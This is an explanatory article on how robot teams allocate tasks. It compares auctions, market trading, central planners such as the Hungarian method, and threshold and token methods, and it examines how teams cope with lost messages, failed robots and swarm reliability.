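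Some tasks went unassigned because every capable robot was busy or charging. MURDOCH then returned an error, and a person had to resubmit the task. Smith's protocol handles this better by letting a manager that receives no bids ask the other computers whether they are busy, ineligible or ranking another task higher. The manager can then wait or loosen its requirements. When most computers are busy, an idle one can also announce that it is available and wait for an offer.

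A second test required close cooperation. Two robots pushed a box too large for them to see past. A third stood in front, watched the box and the goal, and auctioned pushing tasks that lasted three seconds each. The team succeeded in 36 of 40 trials. In ten of the trials, the researchers cut the motor power of one pusher, which stayed in contact and kept reporting that it was fit for work. The watcher detected the lack of progress and stopped offering it tasks, and the team succeeded in nine of those ten trials.

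### What greedy awards can lose

MURDOCH gives each task to the best robot available at that moment. Computer scientists call such a rule greedy, because it takes the best immediate option and never reconsiders. In the earlier two-robot example, such a rule missed the best assignment. With one value changed, the loss is slightly larger:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 10 | 9 |
| Robot B | 9 | 1 |

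Awarding the highest bid first again gives task 1 to A, for a total of 11, while swapping the tasks brings 18.

When all the bids are available at once and no value is negative, the greedy rule always achieves at least half of the best total, a result that Gerkey and Matarić take from a 1983 paper by Avis. For each robot-task pair in the best assignment, either the greedy rule also chose it, or an earlier award worth at least as much had already used its robot or its task. Each award can block at most two pairs, one through its robot and one through its task, so the best total is at most twice the greedy total.

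Prices can eliminate the loss. In the market that Gerkey and Matarić describe, each robot picks the task with the highest profit, which is the task's value to that robot minus its price. When both prices are zero, A and B both pick task 1, so the price of task 1 rises. Once it passes 1, A does better with task 2, while B stays with task 1 until the price reaches 8. At a price of 5, A takes task 2 for a profit of 9 and B takes task 1 for a profit of 4, so they no longer compete.

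This also proves that 18 is the maximum. A robot's value for any task is at most its best profit plus that task's price, so no assignment can be worth more than the sum of all the profits and prices, which here is 9 + 4 + 5 + 0 = 18. The drawback is that the auction takes several rounds of bidding, and more rounds if the price rises in small steps.

MURDOCH can't compare tasks in this way, because they arrive one at a time and a robot keeps the task it has won. The total is therefore 11 if task 1 arrives first, but 18 if task 2 does, because A then takes task 2 for 9 and B takes task 1 for 9. Gerkey and Matarić report that MURDOCH is guaranteed to reach at least one third of the best total possible with hindsight, and that no other method can guarantee more without a forecast or the option to reassign robots.

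That figure comes from a 1993 proof by Kalyanasundaram and Pruhs, which covers values that behave like distances. With arbitrary values, there is no guarantee. Suppose robot A is worth 1 on the first task and 1,000 on the second, while robot B is worth 0.9 and 0. A wins the first task, which leaves B for the second, and the team gets 1. Giving B the first task and A the second would have yielded 1,000.9.

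The half guarantee also fails when a team minimises cost instead of maximising value. Suppose task 1 costs robot A 1 unit and robot B 2 units, while task 2 costs A 2 units and B 1,000. Awarding the cheapest pair first gives task 1 to A and task 2 to B, for a total of 1,001, although the reverse would total only 4. The guarantee fails because a bad leftover pair can add any amount to a total cost, whereas at worst it adds nothing to a total value.

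### Bidding for stops on a route

Teams of robots that have to visit many places needed a separate analysis, because driving distance is something to minimize. Lagoudakis, Markakis and colleagues (2005), in *Auction-Based Multi-Robot Routing*, proved the first guarantees for a range of bidding rules and team objectives. Koenig, Tovey and colleagues (2006), in *The Power of Sequential Single-Item Auctions for Agent Coordination*, explain the main result, which is about the total distance the robots drive.

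The simplest auction offers every target at once, and each robot bids its distance to each target. Koenig and colleagues show that this can make the robots drive much farther than necessary. If ten robots stand in a row, one metre apart, facing ten targets in a parallel row 100 metres away, each robot wins the target opposite it, and together they drive 1,000 metres. A single robot could visit all ten targets by crossing the gap and driving along the row, for a total of 109 metres. With more robots and a wider gap, the ratio between the two totals grows without limit.

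A sequential single-item auction sells one target per round. Each robot bids the distance that the target would add to its path:

bid(r, t) = PC(r, T ∪ {t}) − PC(r, T)

Here T is the set of targets that robot r has already won, and PC is the length of its shortest path through a set of targets from where it stands. The lowest bid wins, and the robots bid again on the remaining targets. In the example, the robot that wins the first target has to travel 100 metres to reach it. That robot can then add the neighbouring target by travelling about one metre further, while the others still bid about 100, so it wins the entire row. The other nine robots never move, which is fine if the goal is to save energy but not always if it is to finish quickly.

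Koenig and colleagues show that the total distance under this auction is at most twice the optimum. They compare the robots' paths with the shortest network of links that connects every target to a robot. A robot can always add a target by detouring from the nearest stop on its path, which lengthens the path by at most twice the distance between the stop and the target. With some further steps, this implies that the winning bids add up to at most twice the length of the network. The best set of paths also connects every target to a robot, so it can't be shorter than the network.

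The auction can make the robots drive 50% farther than the optimum. Suppose a robot, a target, a second robot and a second target are on a line in that order from left to right, one metre apart. In the best plan, each robot drives one metre to the target on its right, for a total of two metres. But the second robot is just as close to the first target and may win it. Reaching the second target as well would then add two metres to its route, while the first robot would have to drive three, so the second robot wins both targets and drives three metres in all. The worst case is therefore between 1.5 and 2 times the optimum, though results in experiments were close to optimal.

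The proof requires a known map, travel distances that are the same for every robot and in both directions, and no detour shorter than the direct route. If a robot finds its path blocked, the team auctions all unvisited targets again, so the guarantee covers each new allocation but not the whole mission. The guarantee also applies only to total distance. Koenig and colleagues found no comparable constant limit for the other team objectives they examined.

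### Why bundles matter, and what they cost

The value of a target often depends on what else a robot has won. Koenig and colleagues describe a robot with one target 2 metres to its left, another 2 metres to its right, and a third target 1 metre beyond that. At first, it bids 2, 2 and 3. Once it has won the nearer target on the right, the farther one would add only 1 metre to its route, while the one on the left would add 4. In a sequential auction, a robot's bids take account of the targets it has already won. But a robot can't bid low on one target in the hope of winning its neighbour later.

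A combinatorial auction removes this limitation by letting robots bid on bundles of targets. For each possible bundle, every robot bids the length of its shortest path through the targets, and an auctioneer picks the combination of bids that covers all the targets with the smallest total length. This gives the optimum, but the computation grows very quickly with the number of targets, for three reasons. The number of bundles doubles with every added target, so ten targets make 1,023 bundles and thirty make more than a billion. To bid on one bundle, a robot has to find the shortest path through all its targets, which is NP-hard. Picking the winning combination is also NP-hard in general. Approximations exist, but they are complicated and don't guarantee the optimum.

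The table compares the auctions on the two rows of ten.

| Auction | Number of bids | Total distance | Worst case for any layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| All targets at once, priced separately | 100 | 1,000 m | No limit |
| One target per round | 100 at most | About 109 m | Between 1.5 and 2 times the optimum |
| Bundles | 10,230 | 109 m | The optimum |

The middle method also stays within its limit if the robots quickly estimate their paths by trying the new target at each position in the existing path and keeping the best position.

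### Auctions without an auctioneer

An auctioneer has to receive the bids, which is difficult when vehicles are far apart and each can reach only its neighbours. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) removes the auctioneer. In its consensus-based bundle algorithm, each vehicle keeps an ordered list of the tasks it has claimed. It also records the highest bid it has heard of for each task and which vehicle made it.

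The vehicles alternate between two steps. In the first, each vehicle builds its bundle one task at a time, always taking the task that adds the most value, provided its bid beats the highest on record. In the second, it exchanges records with its neighbours. A vehicle that has been outbid on a task gives up that task and everything it claimed afterwards, because it calculated its later bids assuming it would also do the earlier task. The steps repeat until all the records match.

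Suppose robots A and B from the earlier table use this method and can each hold only one task. Both claim task 1. When they compare records, B finds that A's bid of 10 beats its own bid of 9, so it drops task 1 and claims task 2. The total is 11, the same as with a greedy auctioneer.

The algorithm guarantees at least half of the best total value on one condition, called diminishing marginal gain. A task must never become more valuable to a vehicle because the vehicle has already taken on others. In symbols, if v(j | b) is what task j adds to a bundle b, then for any larger bundle b′ that contains b:

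v(j | b) ≥ v(j | b′)

Photographing overlapping areas meets this condition because each additional picture shows less that is new. When the condition holds, the vehicles reach the same allocation as a central program that repeatedly awards the highest bid. In simulations, the total value of the allocation has been above 90% of the best possible. If the condition fails, a vehicle's bid for one task can rise after it wins another. The allocation is then no longer guaranteed to achieve at least half the best possible value, and the vehicles may keep outbidding each other and never agree.

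If bids reflect added distance, two targets close together violate the condition, because winning one reduces the distance the other adds. The login service and the account page in the web-shop backlog also violate it, since an agent that wins one has less work to do on the other. The guarantee therefore does not hold in many of the cases where bundles would help most.

Later work relaxed other requirements. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) presents a version of the method for vehicles that don't exchange messages in synchronized rounds. *Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic, Time-Sensitive Tasks* (Buckman, 2018) extends the method to tasks that appear after the team has agreed on an allocation.

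### Trading tasks after the award

Robots can trade tasks after the first allocation. In *TraderBots* (Dias and Stentz, 2003), robots earn revenue for completing tasks, pay for the resources they use and try to maximise their own profit. At any time, a robot can auction any task it holds, and another robot can buy it.

Such trades can repair a bad award. In the line of two robots and two targets, the second robot had won both targets and had to drive three metres. Without the first target it would drive only one, so it should be willing to pay up to 2 to give that target away. The first robot can reach it by driving one metre, so both robots gain at any payment between 1 and 2, and the trade cuts the team's total distance from three metres to the optimum of two. The payment cancels out across the team, so every profitable trade shortens the total distance by the difference between what the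 robot giving up the target saves and what the robot taking it adds.

Robots that sell one task at a time can still get stuck with a poor allocation. If A holds task 1 and B holds task 2, and each has room for only one task, neither can buy from the other, although a swap would raise the total from 11 to 18. Gerkey and Matarić point out that nobody can bound the quality of such a market without knowing exactly when and with whom the robots trade. Dias and Stentz let small groups form around a central planner when that improves efficiency, which can help a team find exchanges that one-to-one sales would not produce.

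Trading also lets a robot hand off work it can no longer do. In *Robust Multirobot Coordination in Dynamic Environments*, Dias, Zinck and colleagues programmed each robot to respond to a detected fault, such as a disconnected laser scanner, by selling the affected tasks, even at a loss. By the time Dias, Zlot and colleagues (2006) surveyed the field in *Market-based multirobot coordination*, researchers had used market methods for jobs ranging from mapping and exploration to robot soccer.

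### What the guarantees assume

All these guarantees compare the result with the best assignment according to the bids, so they are little guide to real performance if the bids don't reflect true costs. Economists who study auctions worry that bidders will misstate their values to gain an advantage. Koenig and colleagues set that problem aside because the designer controls both the auction and the robots' preferences, and Gerkey and Matarić list honesty among MURDOCH's assumptions. But honest bids can still be wrong, and if several robots estimate their costs with random errors, the lowest bid tends to come from one that has underestimated.

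The robots also need a shared objective, which robots with one owner usually have. In TraderBots, a robot that maximizes its own profit helps the team only because all its revenue comes from meeting the team's goals. If two robots belong to different companies, a trade that profits both can still harm a third party, because neither robot counts that party's costs.

Bidding has to take much less effort than the work itself. Smith recommended fairly large and independent tasks, so that the effort of distributing them would not cancel out the gain from sharing. A robot can measure its distance to an object almost instantly and broadcast it in a few dozen bytes, but a language model agent may have to read much of a program before it can judge how hard a bug will be to fix.

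Auctions work well only if the important messages arrive. Dias and colleagues tested this with three robots and 23 places to visit, blocking a growing share of the messages between the robots. The team's performance worsened until about 60% of messages were lost, and further losses made little difference. Losing the acknowledgement of a sale did the most harm, because the buyer and the seller then each considered themselves responsible for the task and could both do it. At very high loss rates, few sales reached that stage, so the robots mostly kept the reasonable allocation they had started with. Each result was an average of only three runs, but the mechanism is clear enough to show how an unreliable network can be worse for a team than no network at all.

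Finally, the auctioneer has to be able to tell whether a task is finished. MURDOCH's designers assumed that a robot overseeing a task can judge its progress, which was reasonable for moving a box that the robot could see. It is less reasonable for a search, because the auctioneer can't confirm a report that a room is empty without sending another robot to look.

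## When does a central planner allocate robots better than an auction?

A central planner, one program that assigns tasks to the whole team, does best when it has accurate information about every robot, can communicate with them all, and can finish its calculation before the situation changes. If each robot needs just one task, it can find the best possible assignment in a fraction of a second. Its advantage shrinks when its information is out of date or messages get lost, and in some experiments robots that head for the nearest task complete just as many tasks.

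Auctions are partly centralized too, because a single auctioneer usually picks the winners. *New task allocation methods for robotic swarms* gives this as one reason why auctions don't always suit swarms. In practice, the two methods differ in how much information has to reach one place. A central planner needs every robot's estimate for every task, whereas an auction can often allocate tasks with a few bids.

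### The Hungarian method

In 1955 Harold Kuhn published the Hungarian method, an exact procedure for matching workers to jobs. It relies on the fact that if every robot gets exactly one task, subtracting the same amount from all of one robot's costs lowers the total of every possible assignment equally, so the best assignment stays the best. Subtracting the same amount from every robot's cost for one task has the same effect.

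Suppose three robots need the following numbers of minutes to reach tasks 1, 2 and 3:

| | Travel times | After step 1 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 2, 4, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Robot B | 3, 7, 7 | 0, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Robot C | 2, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 4 | 0, 0, 3 |

1. Subtract each robot's shortest time from its row, then subtract the smallest number left in each task's column from that column.
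2. Look for an assignment that uses only zeros. There isn't one yet, because B and C both have their only zero at task 1.
3. Subtract 1 from the rows of B and C, and add 1 to the column for task 1. No entry becomes negative, and C gains a zero at task 2.
4. Give task 1 to B, task 2 to C and task 3 to A.

The total is 11 minutes, the lowest possible, because no assignment in a table without negative numbers can total less than zero. A greedy rule would start with one of the two-minute trips to task 1 and take 12 minutes in total if it chose C, or 14 if it chose A. Step 3 acts like a price rise in an auction, since it makes the contested task less attractive to every robot.

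Gerkey and Matarić give the running time of the exact method as proportional to mn² for m robots and n tasks, so doubling both numbers multiplies the running time by about eight. On a 700 MHz Pentium III, their program matched tens of robots with tens of tasks in under a millisecond, and 300 with 300 in under a second. Robot soccer teams had at most 11 players and typically reassigned roles about ten times a second, often by a greedy rule. Gerkey and Matarić note that these teams could easily have used the exact method. It might not have helped much, because anecdotal evidence suggests that greedy rules do extremely well on typical robot problems.

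Collecting the estimates can be harder than calculating the assignment. If 200 robots report on 200 tasks one number at a time, they send 40,000 messages. An auction sometimes needs fewer messages than there are robots. But a robot can put all its estimates in one message, and Gerkey and Matarić judged that central assignment was probably the better choice for teams of fewer than about 200 robots.

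### Schedules, routes and groups

The exact method stops working once robots need schedules. With ten tasks and three robots, there are about 240 million ways to divide the tasks and order each robot's share. With 20 tasks, there are about 560 billion billion, far too many to check one by one.

In exploration, the distance a visit adds to a robot's route depends on its other stops, so the planner has no fixed table of distances for each robot and site. This is the multiple travelling salesperson problem, which is strongly NP-hard even with one salesperson.

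For tasks that need several robots, the planner may have to evaluate every possible group, and a team of 20 robots can form more than a million groups. Airlines face a similar problem when they schedule crews. Gerkey and Matarić cite approximate methods from that field that took at most tens of seconds on mid-1990s workstations to find good solutions to problems with hundreds of rows or columns.

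Large central systems therefore also use approximations. For example, Gerkey and Matarić suggest solving the first round of assignments exactly, then giving each remaining task to the best robot as robots become free. With ten tasks and three robots, the planner solves only the first three assignments exactly. As the backlog grows, this planner behaves more like a greedy auction.

### Six systems compared on paper

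*Multi-robot task allocation* (Gerkey and Matarić, 2003) compares six published systems by how much they compute, how many messages they send and how good their assignments are in the worst case. The table adds the Hungarian method and shows how computation and the number of messages grow with m robots and n tasks, ignoring constant factors.

| System | Computation | Messages | Share of the best total guaranteed |
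|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian method, run centrally | mn² | mn, if sent singly | All of it |
| ALLIANCE | mn per robot, each round | m each round | Half or better |
| Broadcast of Local Eligibility | mn per robot, each round | mn each round | Half |
| M+ | mn per robot, each round | mn each round | Half |
| MURDOCH | Constant per bidder, m for the auctioneer, each task | m per task | One third |
| Dias and Stentz's market | Same as MURDOCH | m per task | One third or better |
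| Dynamic role assignment | Same as MURDOCH | m per task | One third or better |

Most of the rows are nearly identical because almost all the systems use some version of the greedy rule, though their designers described them in very different terms. In ALLIANCE, for example, a robot takes over a task when its "impatience" about that task grows high enough, while M+ and MURDOCH hold auctions. The middle three systems have a better guarantee because they consider all the available tasks together and can reassign them. The last three award tasks one at a time as they arrive, and their guarantee assumes that values behave like distances.

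The comparison leaves out message length and the time a robot takes to compute an estimate. It also favours ALLIANCE, whose robots send fewer messages because they model their teammates' abilities, a computation the table does not count. The guarantees describe worst cases, so they don't show which system would do best in a real building.

### When robots have the wrong positions

For evidence on typical performance, Kalra and Martinoli (2006), in *A Comparative Study of Market-Based and Threshold-Based Task Allocation*, ran the two kinds of method side by side. In a threshold method, a robot starts a task whenever the task's stimulus, a measure of its urgency or closeness, exceeds a set level. No messages are necessary. Here the stimulus was one divided by the distance to the task:

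σ(r, e) = 1 / d(r, e)

The threshold was one divided by the expected distance between robots, so each robot went to the nearest event if that event was closer than the expected distance. If a robot came very close to a teammate, the two were probably heading for the same event, so it moved at random for a short time.

In the market version, each idle robot bid its distance to the nearest unassigned event, and the lowest bid won. The auctioneer refused bids above the same cut-off distance and held a new round whenever a robot finished an event. The market's main advantage was that it never sent two robots to one event.

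Kalra and Martinoli simulated teams of up to 50 robots in an arena of 100 by 100 units. A new event appeared whenever a robot handled one, so 20 were always open. They ran 100 trials of 100 steps for each setting. With perfect information, the market always handled more events with less travel, but it needed significantly more computing time.

They then added random errors to the robots' estimates of their own positions. Once the standard deviation of the errors exceeded about 8 units, the two methods handled the same number of events. The robots still traveled less under the market when there were at least as many robots as events. Errors in the positions of the events had nearly the same effects.

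An error of 8 units is large here because the nearest event was typically only about 12 units away. The effect of an error depends on its size relative to the spacing between tasks. Old information causes errors too. A robot that moves at 2 metres per second and last reported five seconds ago may be 10 metres from its last reported position. That hardly matters if tasks are 200 metres apart, but it can easily change the best assignment if they are 12 metres apart. Kalra and Martinoli did not test an exact central planner, but it would have used the same faulty distances and probably lost much of its advantage too.

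With 40 robots, the market handled as many events with a radio range of 10 to 15 units as with unlimited range, and an average auction at the shorter range had about 15 participants. Robots that compete for an event are usually close to it and therefore to one another, so local auctions include most of the good candidates. That may not be true of tasks that have no location. With no radio at all, each robot was the only bidder in its own auction, so the market worked like the threshold method but with more computation. A robot that waits for orders from a central computer has no such fallback unless its designer adds one.

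### When tasks can't wait

Robots can also pass tasks to one another. *Comparing Market and Token Based Coordination* (Xu, Scerri and Sycara, 2006) compared this approach with a market in an abstract simulator and found that the trade-offs varied greatly between kinds of job. *Token-Based Approach for Scalable Team Coordination* (Xu, 2007) reports detailed experiments from the same line of work.

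In the token method, each task is a message, or token, that agents pass from one to the next until it reaches one capable enough to accept it. An agent guesses where to send a token from the tokens it has received before. Xu compared this method with an auction in which one auctioneer collected bids and calculated the best combination, and treated the auction as a stand-in for a near-optimal central planner. Xu also built a hybrid that sent the auction's announcement as a token to the few agents likely to make the best bids.

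The standard test had 100 simulated agents, 50 tasks and 50 resources, and Xu averaged results over 100 runs of 1,000 steps each. When Xu raised the number of tasks from 50 to as many as 500, the auction earned the most, but the token method earned more than half as much with about a tenth of the messages.

The auction's advantage depended on having bids to compare. Xu varied the number of skills in the team from 3 to 30, and with 30 skills only about three agents could do any given task. The auction's reward fell as the agents became more specialised, while the token method's stayed almost constant.

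Each auction in these experiments stayed open for 50 steps, which is 5% of a 1,000-step run but a quarter of a 200-step run. When Xu cut the runs to 200 steps, the auction still earned the most, but the token method almost matched the hybrid with far fewer messages because it could hand a task to a capable agent immediately. A central planner that collects tasks into batches faces the same tradeoff, since waiting gives it more combinations to compare but delays the tasks it is holding.

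Rapid task arrivals do less harm if robots can switch tasks easily, because the planner can assign a new task at once and correct the allocation later. Each arrival then creates a new assignment problem, which the Hungarian method can solve exactly as long as each robot needs only one task at a time.

### When messages get lost

Rantanen, Mastronarde and colleagues (2019) note in *Decentralized Task Allocation in Lossy Networks* that most coordination methods assume perfect communication, which real wireless networks don't provide. In *Auctions for multi-robot task allocation in communication limited environments*, Otte, Kuhlman and Sofge (2020) compared six kinds of auction in simulation, with communication ranging from perfect to none, and also flew real quadrotors. Many of the auctions performed similarly when every message arrived, but their performance declined differently as communication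 got worse, so the best choice depended on how reliable the network was.

An auction called G-Prim and its repeated version did relatively well on poor links. Otte and colleagues also found a simple way to improve auctions with several rounds by announcing the earlier winners again in each later round. A lost acknowledgement could lead the winning robot and the auctioneer to duplicate work, a problem that Dias and colleagues' tests also showed.

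A team can also run a central method without a central computer. Each robot broadcasts its costs, solves the whole assignment problem and carries out its own part. No single breakdown stops the planning, but the robots must all have the same table of costs. Suppose robot C in the three-robot example never receives B's travel times. A and B still calculate the best plan, which gives task 1 to B, but C calculates the best plan for only itself and A, which gives task 1 to C. Two robots then go to task 1 and nobody goes to task 2, even though every calculation was exact.

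*Experimental Comparison of Decentralized Task Allocation Algorithms Under Imperfect Communication* (Nayak, Yeotikar and colleagues, 2020) compares this method with four others. Simulated aircraft had to visit targets on a 100-by-100-unit map while the researchers dropped messages between aircraft independently, in bursts, or according to a model of fading radio signals. They used 50 random layouts for each setting and measured the longest distance any aircraft flew, which determines when the mission ends.

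With good communication and known targets, the longest route was shorter under a version of the consensus-based bundle algorithm, the auction without an auctioneer, than under the shared Hungarian method. The two methods did not differ significantly in messages sent. The bundle algorithm probably did better because it could plan up to 25 targets ahead, though only approximately, while the Hungarian method found the best assignment for only each aircraft's next target.

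The Hungarian method had no clear advantage when the aircraft also had to search for the targets. When communication was good, it did not produce significantly shorter routes than a simple auction that assigned one task at a time, and it used more messages. When communication was poor, the simple auction was generally the best choice, although another method sometimes produced shorter routes by using more messages.

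### Warehouse fleets

Warehouses are the largest setting in which companies have put robot teams to work, and they suit central planning because the operator owns the building, the network and every robot. *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, 2008) describes a system from the company Kiva, in which small robots lift movable shelves and carry them to workers at the edge of the storage area, who pick out the products for each order. Kiva's first permanent installation opened in 2006, and a large distribution centre might need 500 or more robots. Wurman and colleagues report that bringing shelves to workers at least doubles the workers' productivity. That gain comes mostly from eliminating walking, so it is weak evidence of how well the software assigns jobs.

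Matching 500 vehicles with 500 jobs once is easy. If the work grows with the cube of the team size, Gerkey and Matarić's program would have needed less than five seconds, even on their old machine. The real problem is harder because new orders keep arriving and, if several shelves hold the same product, the planner may have to choose a shelf, a robot and a workstation together. Matching three kinds of things at once is NP-hard in general.

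Once the robots have their jobs, they must travel to them without two robots occupying the same spot at the same moment or crossing the same stretch of floor in opposite directions. A good assignment of jobs does not solve this congestion problem. The robot nearest to a shelf may be the wrong choice if its route runs through a crowded aisle. Its travel time also depends on where the planner sends the other robots, so the planner no longer has the fixed travel times that the Hungarian method requires.

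Some systems assign jobs and plan paths together, while others assign the jobs first and plan the paths afterwards. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) write in *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* that joint methods produce better overall plans but require much more computation. Separating the two steps usually misses the best plan, but it works for large fleets and continuous streams of orders.

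Amazon now has data on congestion at a much larger scale. *DeepFleet* (2025) describes four models that its robotics division trained on the movements of hundreds of thousands of robots in its warehouses worldwide. One model predicts from the neighbourhood of each robot, another treats the whole floor as an image, and the other two represent relations between the robots and the floor in different ways. Two of the four made effective use of more data as the researchers enlarged them. The models are meant to support coordination and planning, and a good forecast could let a planner account for expected traffic when assigning jobs. But the evaluation measured how well the models predict, which doesn't establish that a warehouse using them will deliver more orders.

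### Why hybrids are common

Central methods can consider the whole job at once, while local methods react quickly with little communication, so many designers use each for a different part of the problem. Li and colleagues use a central program to group nearby tasks into clusters, measuring distances that account for walls. The robots then bid for clusters, and each winner chooses tasks within its own cluster. This leaves fewer items to auction and gives each robot a much smaller problem to solve. Li and colleagues report substantially better assignments than earlier methods, in simulation and on real robots. A language model in their system turns a person's instructions, such as avoiding the bushes near a door, into constraints, but conventional algorithms allocate the tasks.

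A second kind of hybrid starts with a quick answer and improves it. In *Hybrid SUSD-Based Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Teams*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) take an initial allocation, for example from a market, and search for a better one. Otte and Correll (2010) apply a similar idea to unreliable networks with their "Any-Com" algorithms. The robots quickly find a workable solution and refine it together for as long as messages get through, so they still have a plan when the connection is bad, though a somewhat worse one.

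When each task needed about four scarce resources at once, Xu's hybrid earned about as much as the full auction with half the messages, because it contacted only the agents likely to bid well.

Hybrids can also reduce the effect of losing the central computer. If the clustering program in Li and colleagues' design stopped, each robot should still be able to finish the cluster it had already won. But new tasks would go unassigned until the program restarted or another machine took over.

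## What happens to a robot team when one member fails or gives false reports?

A robot team usually copes well when a member stops completely, because the others can notice and take over its work. A member that keeps running with a fault, or that sends out false information, can do much more damage. In one experiment, a robot whose motors had failed but whose signals still worked delayed its team by about nine minutes, while a robot that had shut down completely caused a delay of about one minute.

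### Taking over from a stopped robot

When a robot stops working, its teammates have to infer this from its silence or from work that isn't getting done. Auction systems such as MURDOCH rely on contracts with a time limit. If the limit is too short, a second robot may start a task that a slow robot was about to finish, and if it is too long, a stopped robot's task sits untouched until the contract expires.

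Parker, in *ALLIANCE* (1998), criticised earlier negotiation methods for assuming that a robot would eventually finish any task it won, or that some outside monitor would report problems. Parker's system, also named ALLIANCE, has no auctioneer. Each robot regularly broadcasts what it is doing. For every task it can do, it also keeps a number, its motivation, and it starts the task when that number crosses a threshold. The motivation at time t is:

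m(t) = [m(t − 1) + impatience] × need × free × reset × acquiescence

Impatience is the amount by which motivation grows at each step. It is high when nobody is doing the task. It is lower when a teammate has recently reported doing it, but only for a limited time. The other four factors are each 0 or 1, so any of them can wipe out the motivation:

- Need is 0 if the robot's sensors indicate that the task no longer needs doing.
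- Free is 0 if the robot is busy with another task.
- Reset is 0 at the moment the robot first hears that a particular teammate has started the task. Each teammate can trigger this only once, because otherwise a failing robot could block a task forever by repeating its announcement.
- Acquiescence is 0 when the robot gives up on the task. It does so after a set time if a teammate has taken over, or after another set time even if nobody has.

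Parker tested the system on three small robots, GREEN, BLUE and GOLD, which had to locate two mock spills of hazardous waste, move them and report progress. In some runs, Parker obstructed GREEN after it started looking for the spills, and BLUE took over. To illustrate the takeover with invented numbers, suppose the threshold is 100, and BLUE's impatience grows by 1 per second while GREEN reports that it is searching and by 5 per second otherwise.

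1. GREEN announces that it is searching, and BLUE's motivation to search drops to 0.
2. GREEN gets stuck but keeps announcing the search. BLUE has nothing else to do, so its motivation rises by 1 per second.
3. After 100 seconds BLUE reaches the threshold, starts its own search and announces it.
4. GREEN hears the announcement. It has already tried for longer than its limit, so it gives up the search and becomes available for other work.

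Now suppose GREEN loses power after 20 seconds, and BLUE assumes a teammate has failed after 10 seconds of silence. At 30 seconds, BLUE's motivation is 30 and starts rising by 5 per second, so BLUE takes over after 44 seconds instead of 100. The team responds faster to a complete failure than to a stuck robot because a stuck robot's announcements keep its teammates' impatience low.

When one robot takes over another's task, it can disrupt the team's other work. When Parker removed the robot BLUE partway through a run, GOLD took over BLUE's spill. But GOLD had been making all the progress reports, so GOLD and GREEN then had to interrupt their own work to make them.

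Parker also proved that, under certain conditions, either the team completes its mission or a robot has failed. If a robot has failed, the only tasks left undone are ones that a failed robot could do or that depend on its abilities. One condition is that robots never add to the remaining work, but a partially failed robot can. Robots that send false reports also violate the design's assumption that robots "do not lie and are not intentionally adversarial".

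### Why dead motors can be worse than a dead robot

*Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2006) studied a swarm that uses radio to stay together while it travels to a beacon and surrounds it. Following a standard method in safety engineering, the paper listed the faults a robot could have and worked out how each would affect each swarm behaviour. Six faults and five behaviours gave 30 combinations, of which fifteen had no effect on the swarm, nine had minor effects and six had serious effects. In all six serious cases, a motor or control software fault stopped a robot from travelling when the swarm had to move or steer around obstacles.

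The robots in the swarm stay together because each one broadcasts its presence and turns back when it starts to lose contact with its neighbours. This rule becomes a danger when a robot's motors fail but its radio works, because the others still count it as a neighbour and may turn back when they start to leave it behind. Winfield and Nembrini describe the failed robot as an anchor. Total power failure, though worst for the robot itself, harms the swarm least, because the robot sends no signal and the others steer around it as they would any obstacle.

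Bjerknes and Winfield measured this effect in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2013), using ten real robots that signalled by infrared instead of radio. They timed how long the rest of the swarm took to get clear of a failed robot, averaging ten runs for each case. The first row of the table shows the time the swarm would have needed if the failure had not slowed it.

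| Failure | Mean time to get clear |
|---|---|
| No slowing | 328 s |
| One robot, completely dead | 387 s |
| Two robots, completely dead | 453 s |
| One robot, motors only | 879 s |
| Two robots, motors only | 1,279 s |

One completely dead robot delayed the swarm by little compared with the variation between runs. One robot with only its motors dead more than doubled the time the swarm took to reach the beacon. With two such robots, the swarm never reached the beacon in four of the ten runs, and in the other six, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the faulty ones.

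### Why a larger swarm can be less reliable

Extra robots are often described as spares. If each robot fails with probability p and a single working robot is enough, the swarm's reliability is:

R = 1 − p^N

The probability that at least one robot still works rises towards 1 as the number of robots, N, grows. This is a reasonable model of a swarm's reliability in foraging, where one robot can do the whole job, but the swarm in Bjerknes and Winfield's experiments needed at least five working robots to find its way to the beacon.

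Winfield and Nembrini's formula also accounts for anchoring. If pₘ is the chance that a robot loses only its motors and p_d the chance that it dies completely, then:

R = (1 − pₘ)^N − p_d^N

The first term is the chance that no robot becomes an anchor, and the second subtracts the cases in which every robot is dead. With pₘ at 0.001 and p_d at 0.1, the best size is only three or four robots. At 100 robots, reliability falls to about 0.90 because more robots could become anchors. The formula overstates the danger of anchors, since it treats one as fatal and the ten-robot swarm always escaped from one.

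Bjerknes and Winfield instead required at least k of the N robots to be working. If q is the chance that a robot still works after time t, the swarm's reliability is:

R = Σ (from i = k to N) C(N, i) qⁱ (1 − q)^(N − i)

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots from N. They took the average time before a robot breaks down to be eight hours, based on two years of records on 13 robots. Their ten-robot swarm coped with one motor failure but often not with two, so they assumed that a swarm of any size needs 90% of its robots working.

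The time t is how long the swarm takes to escape a failed robot. A larger swarm has farther to go, because its width is proportional to √N, and it moves more slowly, because its speed is proportional to 1/√N. The escape time is therefore proportional to N, at about 88 seconds per robot. Ten robots need about 15 minutes, during which an average of 0.3 robots break down, and a swarm of that size can tolerate one failure. With forty robots, the escape takes almost an hour and an average of 4.6 break down, but the swarm can tolerate only four failures.

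In the model, the 40-robot swarm has a reliability of only 0.5. Raising the average time before a robot breaks down from 8 hours to 24 increases the size of the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 from 20 robots to 70. This limit on size is separate from the critical team size that crowding causes, because it depends on how often robots break down and how long the team takes to recover.

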